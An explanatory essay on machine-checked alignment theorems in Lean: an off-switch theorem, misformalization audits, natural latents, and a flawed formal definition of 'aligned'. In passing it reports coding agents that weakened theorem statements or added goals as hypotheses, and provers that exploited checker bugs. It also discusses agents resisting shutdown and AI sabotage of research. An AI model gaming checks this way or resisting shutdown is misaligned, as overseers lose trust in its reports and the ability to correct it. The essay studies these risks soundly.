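# Alignment theorems a computer can check, and whether they apply to real AI systems

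## What a proof checker confirms and what it leaves to judgment

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers train models, test them and examine their internals. A smaller part is mathematical. Researchers describe a simplified agent, make some assumptions about it, and prove, for example, that any such agent would resist shutdown, or that it would accept it. A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of such a proof follows from stated definitions and axioms. The best known is Lean. A checker can remove almost all doubt that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it cannot determine whether those assumptions hold for the neural networks that companies build.

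### A theorem about an off switch

A toy example is enough to show the different things that can go wrong. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes choices over time. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward, which is a number the agent collects in each state. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.) A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness. To compare policies, add up the rewards, shrink later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and average over everything that chance might do:

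V = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

An agent maximizes expected reward if no other policy has a higher V than its own. Such an agent is one kind of expected utility maximizer, meaning it picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value.

Now let one state be "off", which gives a reward of 0 and which the agent can never leave. Every other state gives a reward of at least r, where r > 0, so being on always gives more reward than being off. In the starting state, the agent can comply, which leads to off, or disable the switch, which leads to some other state. The theorem is that an agent that maximizes expected reward never complies.

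The proof is short. An agent that complies collects no reward afterward, while one that disables the switch collects at least γr at the next step and no negative reward after that. Disabling is better by at least γr, so a policy that ever complies is not optimal.

Someone who wants to draw a conclusion about a real AI system from this has four questions to answer:

1. Does the proof follow?
2. Does the formal statement, meaning the theorem as written in the checker's language with every definition it depends on, match what its author meant?
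3. Does the mathematical model capture the informal worry, which was that an AI system might resist the people trying to turn it off?
4. Does a given trained network fit the model?

Only the question about the proof is mechanical.

### How Lean checks a proof

Every proof in Lean has to be accepted by the kernel, a small program, before it counts. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by one of Lean's developers, describes this design. A mathematician or a language model can find the proof by any method, but the kernel receives it as a chain of elementary steps and checks each one against the rules of Lean's logic. For the off-switch theorem, these steps would include showing that γr is positive when γ and r are.

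Lean accepts axioms without proof, and three are a standard part of its logic. An author can also write "sorry" in place of an unproved step, and Lean turns each "sorry" into an axiom from which anything follows. One command lists all the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can quickly check whether the proof has unproved steps. Authors can add their own axioms too, but the theorem is then valid only relative to them, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. For example, an author could add the axiom "this network maximizes expected reward", and Lean would accept whatever followed from it. The kernel wouldn't test that claim if it were an "if" in the theorem either, but putting it there is more honest because readers will see it.

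The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed one that let a malicious program get a "proof" of any statement past the kernel (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). AI models had become good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unasked. The remedy is to run several independent kernels on the same proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, announced four additional kernels, including one with a machine-checked proof that it is consistent if set theory is.

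These precautions were soon seriously tested. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint announcement that certified the proof and the formal statement of the theorem separately. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement.

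Mechanical checking is not quite infallible, but an error in the derivation is one of the smallest concerns for a theorem that has gone through this process.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

People had to vet the statement, and that isn't always so easy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean compiles without error but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little damage, because a false statement has no proof, so anyone who tries to prove it will find out.

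Errors in a formal statement are dangerous when they leave it provable. Suppose someone formalizing the off-switch theorem writes "every state has a reward greater than 0" and, on another line, "the off state has a reward of 0", forgetting that off is itself a state. No decision process meets both conditions. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the kernel would accept a proof of the theorem and also a proof of the opposite theorem, that the agent always complies. A formal statement that passes the checker but doesn't mean what its author intended is usually called a misformalization, and researchers have measured how often these occur.

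Reading the statement carefully is the only real defence, and how much reading that takes varies enormously. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. Sometimes the code simply concerns a different theorem. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and by Xena's count the code for about 38 of them does not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

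Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, thinks it is still very worthwhile to have a person check a short statement and a machine check the long proof, but adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. This division of work is probably somewhat less useful for alignment theorems than for number theory. Mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, so they can check the Lean definition against that shared meaning, but there is no comparable agreement about "agent" or "goal".

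### From the model to a trained network

Even if the formal statement is exactly what its author meant, the model still differs from the situation behind the informal worry. That worry concerned an AI system and the people trying to turn it off, but the model has no people in it. Shutdown is permanent in the model, while an operator can restart a real system, and a company may be running thousands of copies of it. Disabling the switch is a single action in the model, but a real system might resist by talking somebody out of using the switch. Readers could disagree about whether these differences hardly matter or are the whole problem, and the theorem doesn't settle that question.

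It is also hard to tell whether a particular network fits the model, because of how people make networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the network produces outputs for a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how bad they are. The training program then uses calculus to find the gradient, ∇L(w), which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the process many times. A language model first learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. It then usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which developers or their software score its outputs and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs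 more likely.

The score in reinforcement learning is also called "reward", which is easy to confuse with the reward in the theorem. In the theorem, reward is the quantity that the agent's policy maximizes, while in training it is a number that the training program uses to change the network's weights. Training tends to raise the reward in the situations it covers, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished network gets the highest possible reward even in those situations, let alone in one that never came up, such as an operator reaching for the off switch. Much of the dispute over whether trained agents would seek power is about this difference between maximizing reward and being trained with it.

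Every model differs from reality somewhere, and that alone is no objection to it. A driver with 120 kilometres to go at 60 kilometres an hour expects to arrive in two hours. The calculation treats the car as a point, which is false but harmless. It also assumes that a bridge on the route is open. If the bridge is closed, the arithmetic is still right, but the driver won't arrive in two hours. The open bridge is an essential assumption, meaning that the conclusion fails without it.

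The off-switch theorem's conclusion still holds when some of its modelling assumptions are relaxed, but not others. An agent that only nearly maximizes reward still disables the switch nearly always. Complying with probability p lowers the agent's value by at least pγr, so a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible complies with probability at most ε/(γr). With γ = 0.9, r = 1 and ε = 0.09, that comes to 10%. But the conclusion depends on the sign of the reward. If every state except off gives a reward below 0, the same reasoning shows that the agent switches itself off at the first opportunity. And for a trained language model, it isn't clear what number would correspond to r.

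An assumption can also be acceptable for one conclusion but not for another. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, found by a group of about 10,000 agents in an AI system. It shows that, under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that finding the proof took 88 hours and putting it into Lean took another 17. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous medium with no molecules. That assumption is accurate enough for designing aircraft, but no real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe a real fluid by the time the speed becomes unbounded. Accordingly, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports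 no immediate practical consequences, although the result is of the first importance to mathematics.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related complaint about AI safety in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes between the properties that should always hold, the specification of what a system does, the implementation, and reality. Every gap between these is a difficulty for formal methods. Some researchers propose to prove AI systems safe relative to a model of the world and a safety specification. Hatfield-Dodds argues that this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds also considers networks of even a few billion weights far too large to verify directly. Given that there are proofs of 17 million lines, I think size alone is a weaker objection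 than the accuracy of the world model, which a proof can't establish.

 Hatfield-Dodds is not against formal verification, only against over-claiming for it, and wants it as one part of a portfolio.

Proving a theorem about abstract agents doesn't require examining any network's weights. But applying the theorem to a particular network requires judging whether that network is, exactly or closely enough, the kind of agent the theorem describes. That judgment needs evidence about the network, which the proof doesn't provide.

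### Why cheap proofs make this pressing

All this matters more now that proofs are easier to produce. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experienced users of Lean, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can presumably prove a good share of the alignment theorems that people want to state. Working out which theorems are worth stating has not become easier nearly as quickly.

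How much a proof checker helps alignment research depends on how much of that research resembles proving things. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research tries to improve a number, such as accuracy at predicting text. Ordinary science uses experiments, often with mathematics that others can check, and people have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people think and argue, but no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check, even when the AIs doing it might be sabotaging it, because a strong check on the output reduces the need to trust whoever produced it. Large amounts of checkable research could then improve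 the tools for evaluating the rest.

An alignment theorem falls into more than one of Carlsmith's categories. Its derivation is about as easy to check as research gets, but Carlsmith counts formalizing alignment-relevant concepts as conceptual research, so the choice of definitions is grouped with philosophy.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, are more worried. Their argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* doesn't depend on an AI sabotaging the work. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. For example, proving a mathematical result is a crisp task, and deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy one. People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but on others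 they make systematic errors. If developers train an AI on human approval of tasks where people make such errors, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice.

The evidence for this prediction is weaker than the argument for it. The paper cites models that wrote compelling but false proofs and cheated on coding tests, but says many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The prediction is about errors that people would miss, which are hard to count almost by definition.

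Carlsmith and the institute's researchers agree that proofs are easy to check and that it is hard to judge what they imply for a real system. They disagree about how far the track record of ordinary science is a guide. Bowkis and colleagues attribute that record to repeated correction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Experiment and a better theory eventually corrected the error, and nothing terrible happened in the meantime. But a developer who relies on an overoptimistic safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith would presumably reply that researchers can first do many useful experiments on weaker systems. That is true, but someone then has to judge whether the weaker systems are a good guide to the stronger one.

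The institute's researchers also warn against adding up results that share an assumption. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that the next AI model is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave, so anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. The same would be true of ten checked theorems about expected utility maximizers. If trained networks are nothing like such maximizers, none of the ten is evidence about those networks, even though every proof is correct.

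## Natural latents: an alignment theorem proved by AI, and the risk of formalizing the wrong claim

One alignment theorem comes from John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study whether different minds, human or artificial, tend to arrive at the same concepts. If they do, people might be able to find a concept such as "tree" inside an AI system and know that it is the one they mean. The theorem's first proof was wrong. Language models produced the second, which nobody has put into readable prose. For a short time, a follow-up proved something other than what its author meant.

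### What a natural latent is

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the data. Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Tuesday. The two days' results are related, because many heads on Monday make many heads on Tuesday more likely. The coin's bias accounts for the whole relation, so someone who knows the bias learns nothing about Tuesday from Monday's results. Either day's results are also enough to estimate the bias quite well. A latent is natural if it has both properties. Researchers hope that observers who see different data will still arrive at the same natural latents, because each part of the data contains the information needed to estimate them.

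These properties rarely hold exactly, so the theorem uses a measure of how far a latent falls short. I(A;B|C), the conditional mutual information, is the average number of bits that A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. A latent Λ has three error terms:

- I(X;Y|Λ), the mediation error, is what X and Y still reveal about each other to someone who knows Λ.
- I(Λ;X|Y), a redundancy error, is what X reveals about Λ to someone who knows Y.
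- I(Λ;Y|X) is the other redundancy error, with X and Y swapped.

The coin's bias is a stochastic latent, since even all 2,000 flips don't determine it exactly. A deterministic latent is a function of the data, Γ = f(X,Y), such as the fraction of heads rounded to the nearest tenth. Deterministic latents are easier to work with, because anyone with the data can compute them. Their redundancy errors simplify to H(Γ|Y) and H(Γ|X), where H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once you know B.

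The theorem is that there is a constant C with the following property. For any X and Y with finitely many possible values, and any joint distribution, some deterministic latent Γ satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)]

for every latent Λ. The same C works however many values X and Y can take. So if any nearly natural latent exists, a nearly natural deterministic one exists too, and its total error is at most C times as large.

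### From 9 to 1771 to less than 7

Wentworth and Lorell first thought they had a proof with C = 9. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid intermediate step, which invalidated the whole proof, and repairing it by hand was very hard. About a year later, in 2026, Lorell spent roughly a month trying different ways to get language models to write the statement in Lean and search for a proof. This produced a checked proof with C = 1771. Lorell published no prose version and had not examined the proof's internals very carefully.

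Another researcher had tried the same thing with a different model and soon had a similar claimed result. When asked to formalize it, the model found and fixed flaws in its argument dozens of times. The work was always supposedly a couple of sessions from finished, and the researcher eventually gave up. In prose, an argument like that could easily have passed for a proof, which is more or less what had happened the first time.

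Other people then worked from Lorell's files, mostly with language models, and lowered the constant to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7, each time with a Lean proof. Lorell had expected the true value to be about 1.838 because that number kept turning up in numerical tests, and Gillen and Harwood had found roughly the same number. Contributors showed that this was too low by finding distributions that need a constant of at least 1.948, then 1.96, and eventually more than 2. The last result uses a distribution built from 30 points on a circle and rests on a rigorous computer calculation rather than a Lean proof. The best constant is therefore between 2 and 7.

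### A noisy bit, and a stronger claim that is false

The smallest interesting example has a single fair coin flip X and a copy Y that is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who sees Y still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X, because −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469. X and Y therefore share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Here are three latents and their errors:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
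|---|---|---|---|
| A constant, which carries no information | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0.531 |
| X itself | 0 | 0.469 and 0 | 0.469 |
| A hidden bit of which X and Y are both noisy copies | 0 | 0.171 and 0.171 | 0.342 |

The constant and X are deterministic, and no deterministic latent has a lower total error than X. A deterministic latent sorts the four possible pairs of values for X and Y into groups, and any sorting into more than one group has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469. The hidden bit is stochastic. If X and Y each differ from it independently about 5.3% of the time, they differ from each other 10% of the time, as the example requires. The hidden bit's total error is lower than that of any deterministic latent, but only by a factor of about 1.37, which is well within the theorem's bound.

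One of the people working on the follow-ups disliked that the theorem bounds only the sum of the errors, and wanted a stronger version in which Γ would have a mediation error no larger than Λ's and redundancy errors within a constant factor of Λ's. A language model, Claude Opus 5, found that the noisy bit refutes this. Let Λ reveal X with probability 1% and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 0.99 × 0.531 ≈ 0.526, and its redundancy errors are 0.01 × 0.469 ≈ 0.0047. The constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531, slightly more than Λ's. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469, or at least 100 times Λ's. If the probability is 0.1%, the ratio is at least 1,000, and it keeps growing as the probability shrinks, so no constant factor is large enough.

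The failure depends on requiring Γ and Λ to have exactly equal mediation error. If Γ's error may exceed Λ's by any fixed amount, however small, the constant latent becomes acceptable once the probability of revealing X is low enough. A stochastic latent can randomize between revealing X and revealing nothing, with any probability, but a deterministic latent must do one or the other.

The true theorem and the false one have the same English summary, "if there is a good stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one that is nearly as good". Anyone who wants to rely on the result has to know which one the Lean code contains.

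### How people checked the statement

Several readers of the Lean code thought that its definitions and main statement matched the intended theorem. Stronger evidence came from a separate formalization of the same conjecture, which another researcher had written without AI before Lorell's proof came out. That version follows from Lorell's with a small amount of connecting code, so a mistake in Lorell's statement would matter only if the independent version had a mistake too.

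The same researcher ran the proof through Comparator, a stricter checking tool. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes it as a trusted evaluator that allows only a conservative set of axioms and bars some risky shortcuts, including trusting the output of compiled code. Comparator also compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. The researcher could therefore accept the theorem without trusting any AI output.

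In a follow-up, one contributor extended the theorem from two observed variables to any number, with a Lean proof written mainly by GPT-5.6. The contributor reported having looked over the statements and definitions and being happy with them. Shortly afterward, while answering a question about the proof's error measure, the contributor noticed that the proof covered weak natural latents instead of the intended strong ones. A strong natural latent can be recovered from any single variable, while a weak one can be recovered from any set that leaves out just one variable.

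The difference is large. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, and let C record whether they match. Any two of these determine A, so A meets the weak recovery condition perfectly. But B alone reveals nothing about A, so A fails the strong condition. With only two variables, leaving one out leaves one, so the weak and strong definitions are the same. Even a careful reader of the original theorem would have had no reason to distinguish them. The contributor has since added proofs for both versions and all those in between.

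### How a formal statement goes wrong

The error was a fairly subtle misformalization. The common ways to misformalize a claim are easier to see in a theorem from first-year calculus. The extreme value theorem is that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum on that interval. More formally, for all a ≤ b and every function f that is continuous on [a, b], there is a c in [a, b] such that f(x) ≤ f(c) for all x in [a, b].

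If the author forgets to require continuity, the statement becomes false. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x except that f(1) = 0. The values get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. This error is fairly harmless, like the one in Fermat's Last Theorem, because dropping a hypothesis always makes a theorem stronger, so the result is either false or more general than the author needed.

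It isn't always obvious whether a formal statement that differs from the original is wrong or just more general. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a textbook exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the condition that the vector space is finite-dimensional. The Lean version is a true generalization of the exercise, although they describe the condition as essential. The result also holds in infinite dimensions because every subspace has a complement, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include.

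Dropping a condition from the conclusion is much worse, because it makes the theorem weaker. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a word problem in which 12 candies are shared among some children so that each gets 4. The formal version requires only that the answer divide 12, so the wrong answer 6 is provable as well as the right answer, 3.

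Swapping quantifiers can make a theorem trivial. In the extreme value theorem, a single c must satisfy f(x) ≤ f(c) for every x. If someone instead writes "for every x there is a c such that f(x) ≤ f(c)", then c can depend on x, and choosing c = x proves the statement for any function, continuous or not.

As in the off-switch example, the hypotheses could contradict each other. The author might write a < b in one place and b < a in another, and could then even prove that f has no maximum. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this kind of error in a combinatorics benchmark, where a condition meant to pick out the smallest period of a sequence was impossible to meet.

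The hardest mistake to spot is a definition that contains the conclusion. Suppose someone defines a "regular" function as a continuous one that reaches a maximum on every closed interval, then proves that regular functions reach a maximum on [a, b]. The theorem looks right to anyone who doesn't look up "regular", but its proof only restates the definition. This is probably the main danger for alignment theorems, where the author has to define words like "safe" and "aligned".

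### How often it happens

The error rate depends on who writes the statements and on what subject, so no single figure would mean much. Several audits from 2026, each using a different method, still give a rough idea of how common errors are.

The proofs themselves are rarely at fault. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) checked 635 released proofs by two AI provers, and all of them passed the kernel check with no unproved steps. On one test set, though, a language-comparison program rated 15.2% of the formal statements as misaligned with the original problems. These ratings did not come from human judges, but the rate is close to the one experts found in another study.

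Lin and colleagues have a more convincing but narrower test. If a problem has only one right answer, but two different answers can be proved from its formal statement, the statement must be wrong. On 626 competition problems, this test caught 1.8% of the statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model at the time, and at least 6.1% of those written by smaller open models trained for formalization. The true error rates must be higher, since a wrong statement can still have a unique answer.

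Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked certificate of a fault. These counts aren't error rates, because the audit covered 13 overlapping versions of the collections, and half of the certified faults were statements that one collection had entered as axioms. The largest collection had 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems. Many faults make a problem impossible instead of easy. Two AI provers tried 20 such problems and solved none as originally written. After the researchers corrected the problems, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

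All this concerns the translation of true statements. What happens when the informal claim is false matters at least as much for alignment research, and the results there are worse. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning, altered each one to make it invalid, and gave both versions to eight AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The translators often "silently corrected" the invalid step into something provable. In one case, the step involved a real number x with 3ˣ = 5. The translator made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the false conclusion followed from the contradiction.

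All four specialized translators frequently repaired incorrect steps, and those that translated correct steps best were the most likely to do so. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training on correct proofs. Four general-purpose models repaired incorrect steps much less often.

Agents that write both the statement and the proof may also make the proof easier by changing the statement. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, asked coding agents to formalize results about numerical methods. Without explicit instructions, one agent would take inequalities it was supposed to prove and add them as hypotheses. Another couldn't prove a theorem for several variables and started proving the one-variable version instead, until the researchers reminded it of their rule that "a faithful sorry is worth more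 than a dishonest theorem" ("sorry" marks an unproved step). Such rules helped a good deal, but experts still had to check the statements.

### Remedies, and what they can't fix

Because the kernel checks the proof, a reviewer can skip anything that appears only there. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that finds what is left to review. It starts from the theorem's statement and collects the definitions in it, then the definitions inside those, and so on, without following references that occur only in proofs of theorems. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this reduced the number of items to review from 227 to 14.

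The average reduction was 94 to 99% in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project made up mostly of definitions. Alignment theorems are likely to be more like the cryptography project. The tool also takes Lean's main library as given, which is reasonable for a concept like "continuous function", but no such library has a vetted definition of "agent".

Negation tests are easy to run and need no human judgment. One test is to have a prover try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. If it succeeds, the theorem is vacuous, because nothing can satisfy its hypotheses. Another, which Cornish and colleagues used, is to change the informal claim into a false one, translate it again and check whether the result is still provable. These tests can reveal an error, but passing them doesn't show that the translation is correct. Cornish and colleagues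 point out that a translator would pass perfectly if it turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1".

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a finer test, which generates claims that should or shouldn't follow from the informal theorem and checks which of them follow from the formal one. In the paper's benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, this test caught 89.6% of the wrong formalizations, with a 3% false-alarm rate, while using a language model to judge the pairs directly caught 63.3%. But the test also relies on a language model to write the claims and translate them into Lean, so a misunderstanding could affect both sides of the comparison.

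Writing two independent formalizations, as was done for the natural latents theorem, takes more work and is probably better. It protects well against typing errors and forgotten conditions, but less well against a misunderstanding that both authors share. If two people had each formalized natural latents for two variables and then extended their definitions in the most obvious way, both might have ended up with the weak version.

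Language models are not yet reliable at the comparison. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) reports a benchmark in which eight models had to link each phrase of an informal statement to the matching Lean code and mark every mismatch. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found all the defects in only 34.3% of the defective items. Experts miss mismatches too. One of the paper's examples is a theorem about vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, which an earlier, expert-curated collection had formalized only for the complex numbers.

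Only someone who knows the textbook can spot that error, because nothing in the theorem shows which numbers it concerns. Feng and colleagues therefore also removed the context from some items, which left 85 impossible to judge. The right response was to report that the question had no definite answer, which the best model did 28.2% of the time. More often, the models gave a definite verdict that the available information couldn't support.

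In mathematics, a reviewer can usually find the missing context, but nobody can look up what "aligned" means. If the informal claim is vague, two careful people can write different but defensible formal versions of it, and no test will show which is correct. At best, a formalization then makes the choice visible so that others can argue about it.

### A Lean definition of "aligned"

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a good test case, because a lot of alignment theory starts from it. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's preferences have to meet four axioms:

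- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences don't go in circles.
- Continuity: if it prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers.

The theorem is that such an agent acts as an expected utility maximizer, with some fixed utility for each outcome.

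*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes this theorem in Lean and presents the result as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. The theorem has been standard since the 1940s and isn't in doubt. The alignment part rests on a new definition, AlignedAIPreferences, which adds two conditions to the axioms.

One condition is a "deference principle". Li explains in prose, roughly, that if humans prefer p to everything they prefer q to, the AI should prefer p to q. This is sensible, since p is then at least as good as q by human standards. However, the Lean code swaps p and q in the human part, so if humans prefer q to everything they prefer p to, the AI must rank p at least as high as q.

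For example, p could be a patient's certain death and q the patient's certain recovery. If humans prefer death to some outcome, they presumably prefer recovery to it too. The definition as coded therefore requires an "aligned" AI to rank death at least as high as recovery.

The other condition is a "safety constraint", which Li describes as ensuring that the AI avoids choices that risk catastrophe. In the code, the constraint is that for any lottery p with some chance of a catastrophe, there is a lottery q that the AI ranks at least as high as p. But every lottery ranks at least as high as itself, so q can always be p, and every AI whose preferences meet the axioms satisfies the constraint.

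An AI satisfies these conditions if it is indifferent between all outcomes, including catastrophes, or if its preferences are the exact reverse of a rational human's. An AI that shares that human's preferences doesn't satisfy them, unless the human is indifferent between all outcomes. Lean reports no error because a definition can't be false.

The central guarantee in the section on learning rewards from human feedback is that a reward model which fits the data has complete and transitive preferences. Li assumes this as an axiom without proving it, and the axiom is inconsistent with the rest of the code. The code gives a formula for a reward model's preferences, but Lean treats the formula as a default that anyone can override. So one can define a reward model that prefers one particular lottery to another and makes no other comparisons. This model fits a dataset containing only that comparison,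 so the axiom implies that it can compare any two lotteries. That is a contradiction, which lets one prove any statement. The utility theorem doesn't need the axiom.

Li marks several pieces of the code as simplified or as placeholders. One is the function meant to extract utilities from preferences. It returns 0 for every outcome, but a comment in the code lists its output for some technology stocks as 0.85, 0.72 and 0.65. The surrounding text still refers to "machine-checked guarantees" of alignment.

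Reading two lines of code slowly is enough to find the reversed condition, and a routine test would also have found it. Before proving anything about a definition of "aligned", an author can use Lean to confirm that an obviously aligned agent meets it and an obviously misaligned one doesn't. This would rule out a reversed definition, though it wouldn't settle what "aligned" should mean.

### When the checker itself is wrong

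Errors in the checker are rare by comparison. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof-search command report success without producing anything the kernel had properly checked. The bug was in the software around the kernel, not the kernel itself. At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek's researchers had claimed for their prover depended on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

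The bug that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 was in the kernel, which mishandled some malformed nested inductive types. Nested inductive types are data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. A co-author of Candle, a rival proof checker that has itself been formally verified, discovered the bug. He used it to publish a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers, as part of a company launch.

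The fake didn't fool people for long, since anyone who reviewed it could find the trick, and so could Claude. The trick worked only because a program passed the malformed type directly to Lean's internals. The same type written as ordinary Lean code produces an error before it reaches the kernel.

Two formal-methods specialists have since bet $256 on whether flaws will stay that easy to find. One of them expects that within a year, an AI-written Lean proof of something significant will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds a flaw. Either a bug or a subtly wrong statement would count, and judging by the audits, a wrong statement seems the more likely way for that specialist to win.

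A checker bug is not a serious worry for the natural latents theorem, because contributors have proved it several times with different constants, and one of them rewrote the entire proof.

### What the theorem would need to apply to a trained network

So the theorem is almost certainly true, and its formal statement is almost certainly the intended one. But it is about two random variables and doesn't involve neural networks. To use it to learn about the concepts in a trained network, a researcher would have to supply several things that aren't in the Lean files.

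First, a researcher has to choose X and Y and find their joint distribution. For a language model, X and Y could be two passages from the same document. The model assigns probabilities to text, so the distribution exists in principle, but there are far too many possible passages to enumerate, and the researcher could only estimate the error terms from samples.

They would also need a latent that is already close to natural, because the theorem only converts one good latent into another. A latent that carries no information has a total error of I(X;Y), so the bound is useful only if it is lower than that. Suppose the two passages share 10 bits of information. For the bound to be useful, the total error of the stochastic latent has to be below about 1.4 bits with C = 7, whereas it would have had to be below about 0.006 bits with C = 1771, so reducing the constant has practical value.

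Even then, the theorem would show only that a suitable function of the data exists, not that the network computes it. In an idealized case, there is an argument that the network must compute it. Suppose Γ has no redundancy error, so X and Y each determine it exactly, and suppose the network predicts Y from X perfectly. Its predictions then include only values of Y that go with the right value of Γ, so the internal state that produces them must contain enough information to work out Γ.

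Real networks don't predict perfectly, and real latents have errors, so the argument would need a version that tolerates both. Containing enough information to work out Γ is also a weak property, because the information could be scattered across the network in a form that nobody can read, or the network might never use Γ as a unit in its later computation. Finding out whether either is true requires experiments on the network's internal structure, the subject of research on causal abstraction.

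The last step would be to show that Γ is the concept people had in mind. The argument is that human observers face the same data and would settle on the same latent, but this assumes as much about people as about networks. One contributor who used a great many tokens on the proof doesn't consider the theorem particularly important for the wider research program. A simpler proof might help more than a smaller constant, since researchers could use it to see which of the theorem's conditions they can relax when the network and the data don't quite meet them.

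## Power-seeking theorems: from most reward functions to trained agents

The off-switch theorem assumes that every other state gives more reward than being off, so anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the conclusion. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove something similar while assuming almost nothing about what the agent wants. They start from instrumental convergence, an informal idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others proposed. The idea is that some things, such as money or staying in operation, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. The theorems make "almost any goal" precise by counting reward functions. Most of the dispute is about whether we can infer anything about a trained network from such a count.

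### Counting reward functions

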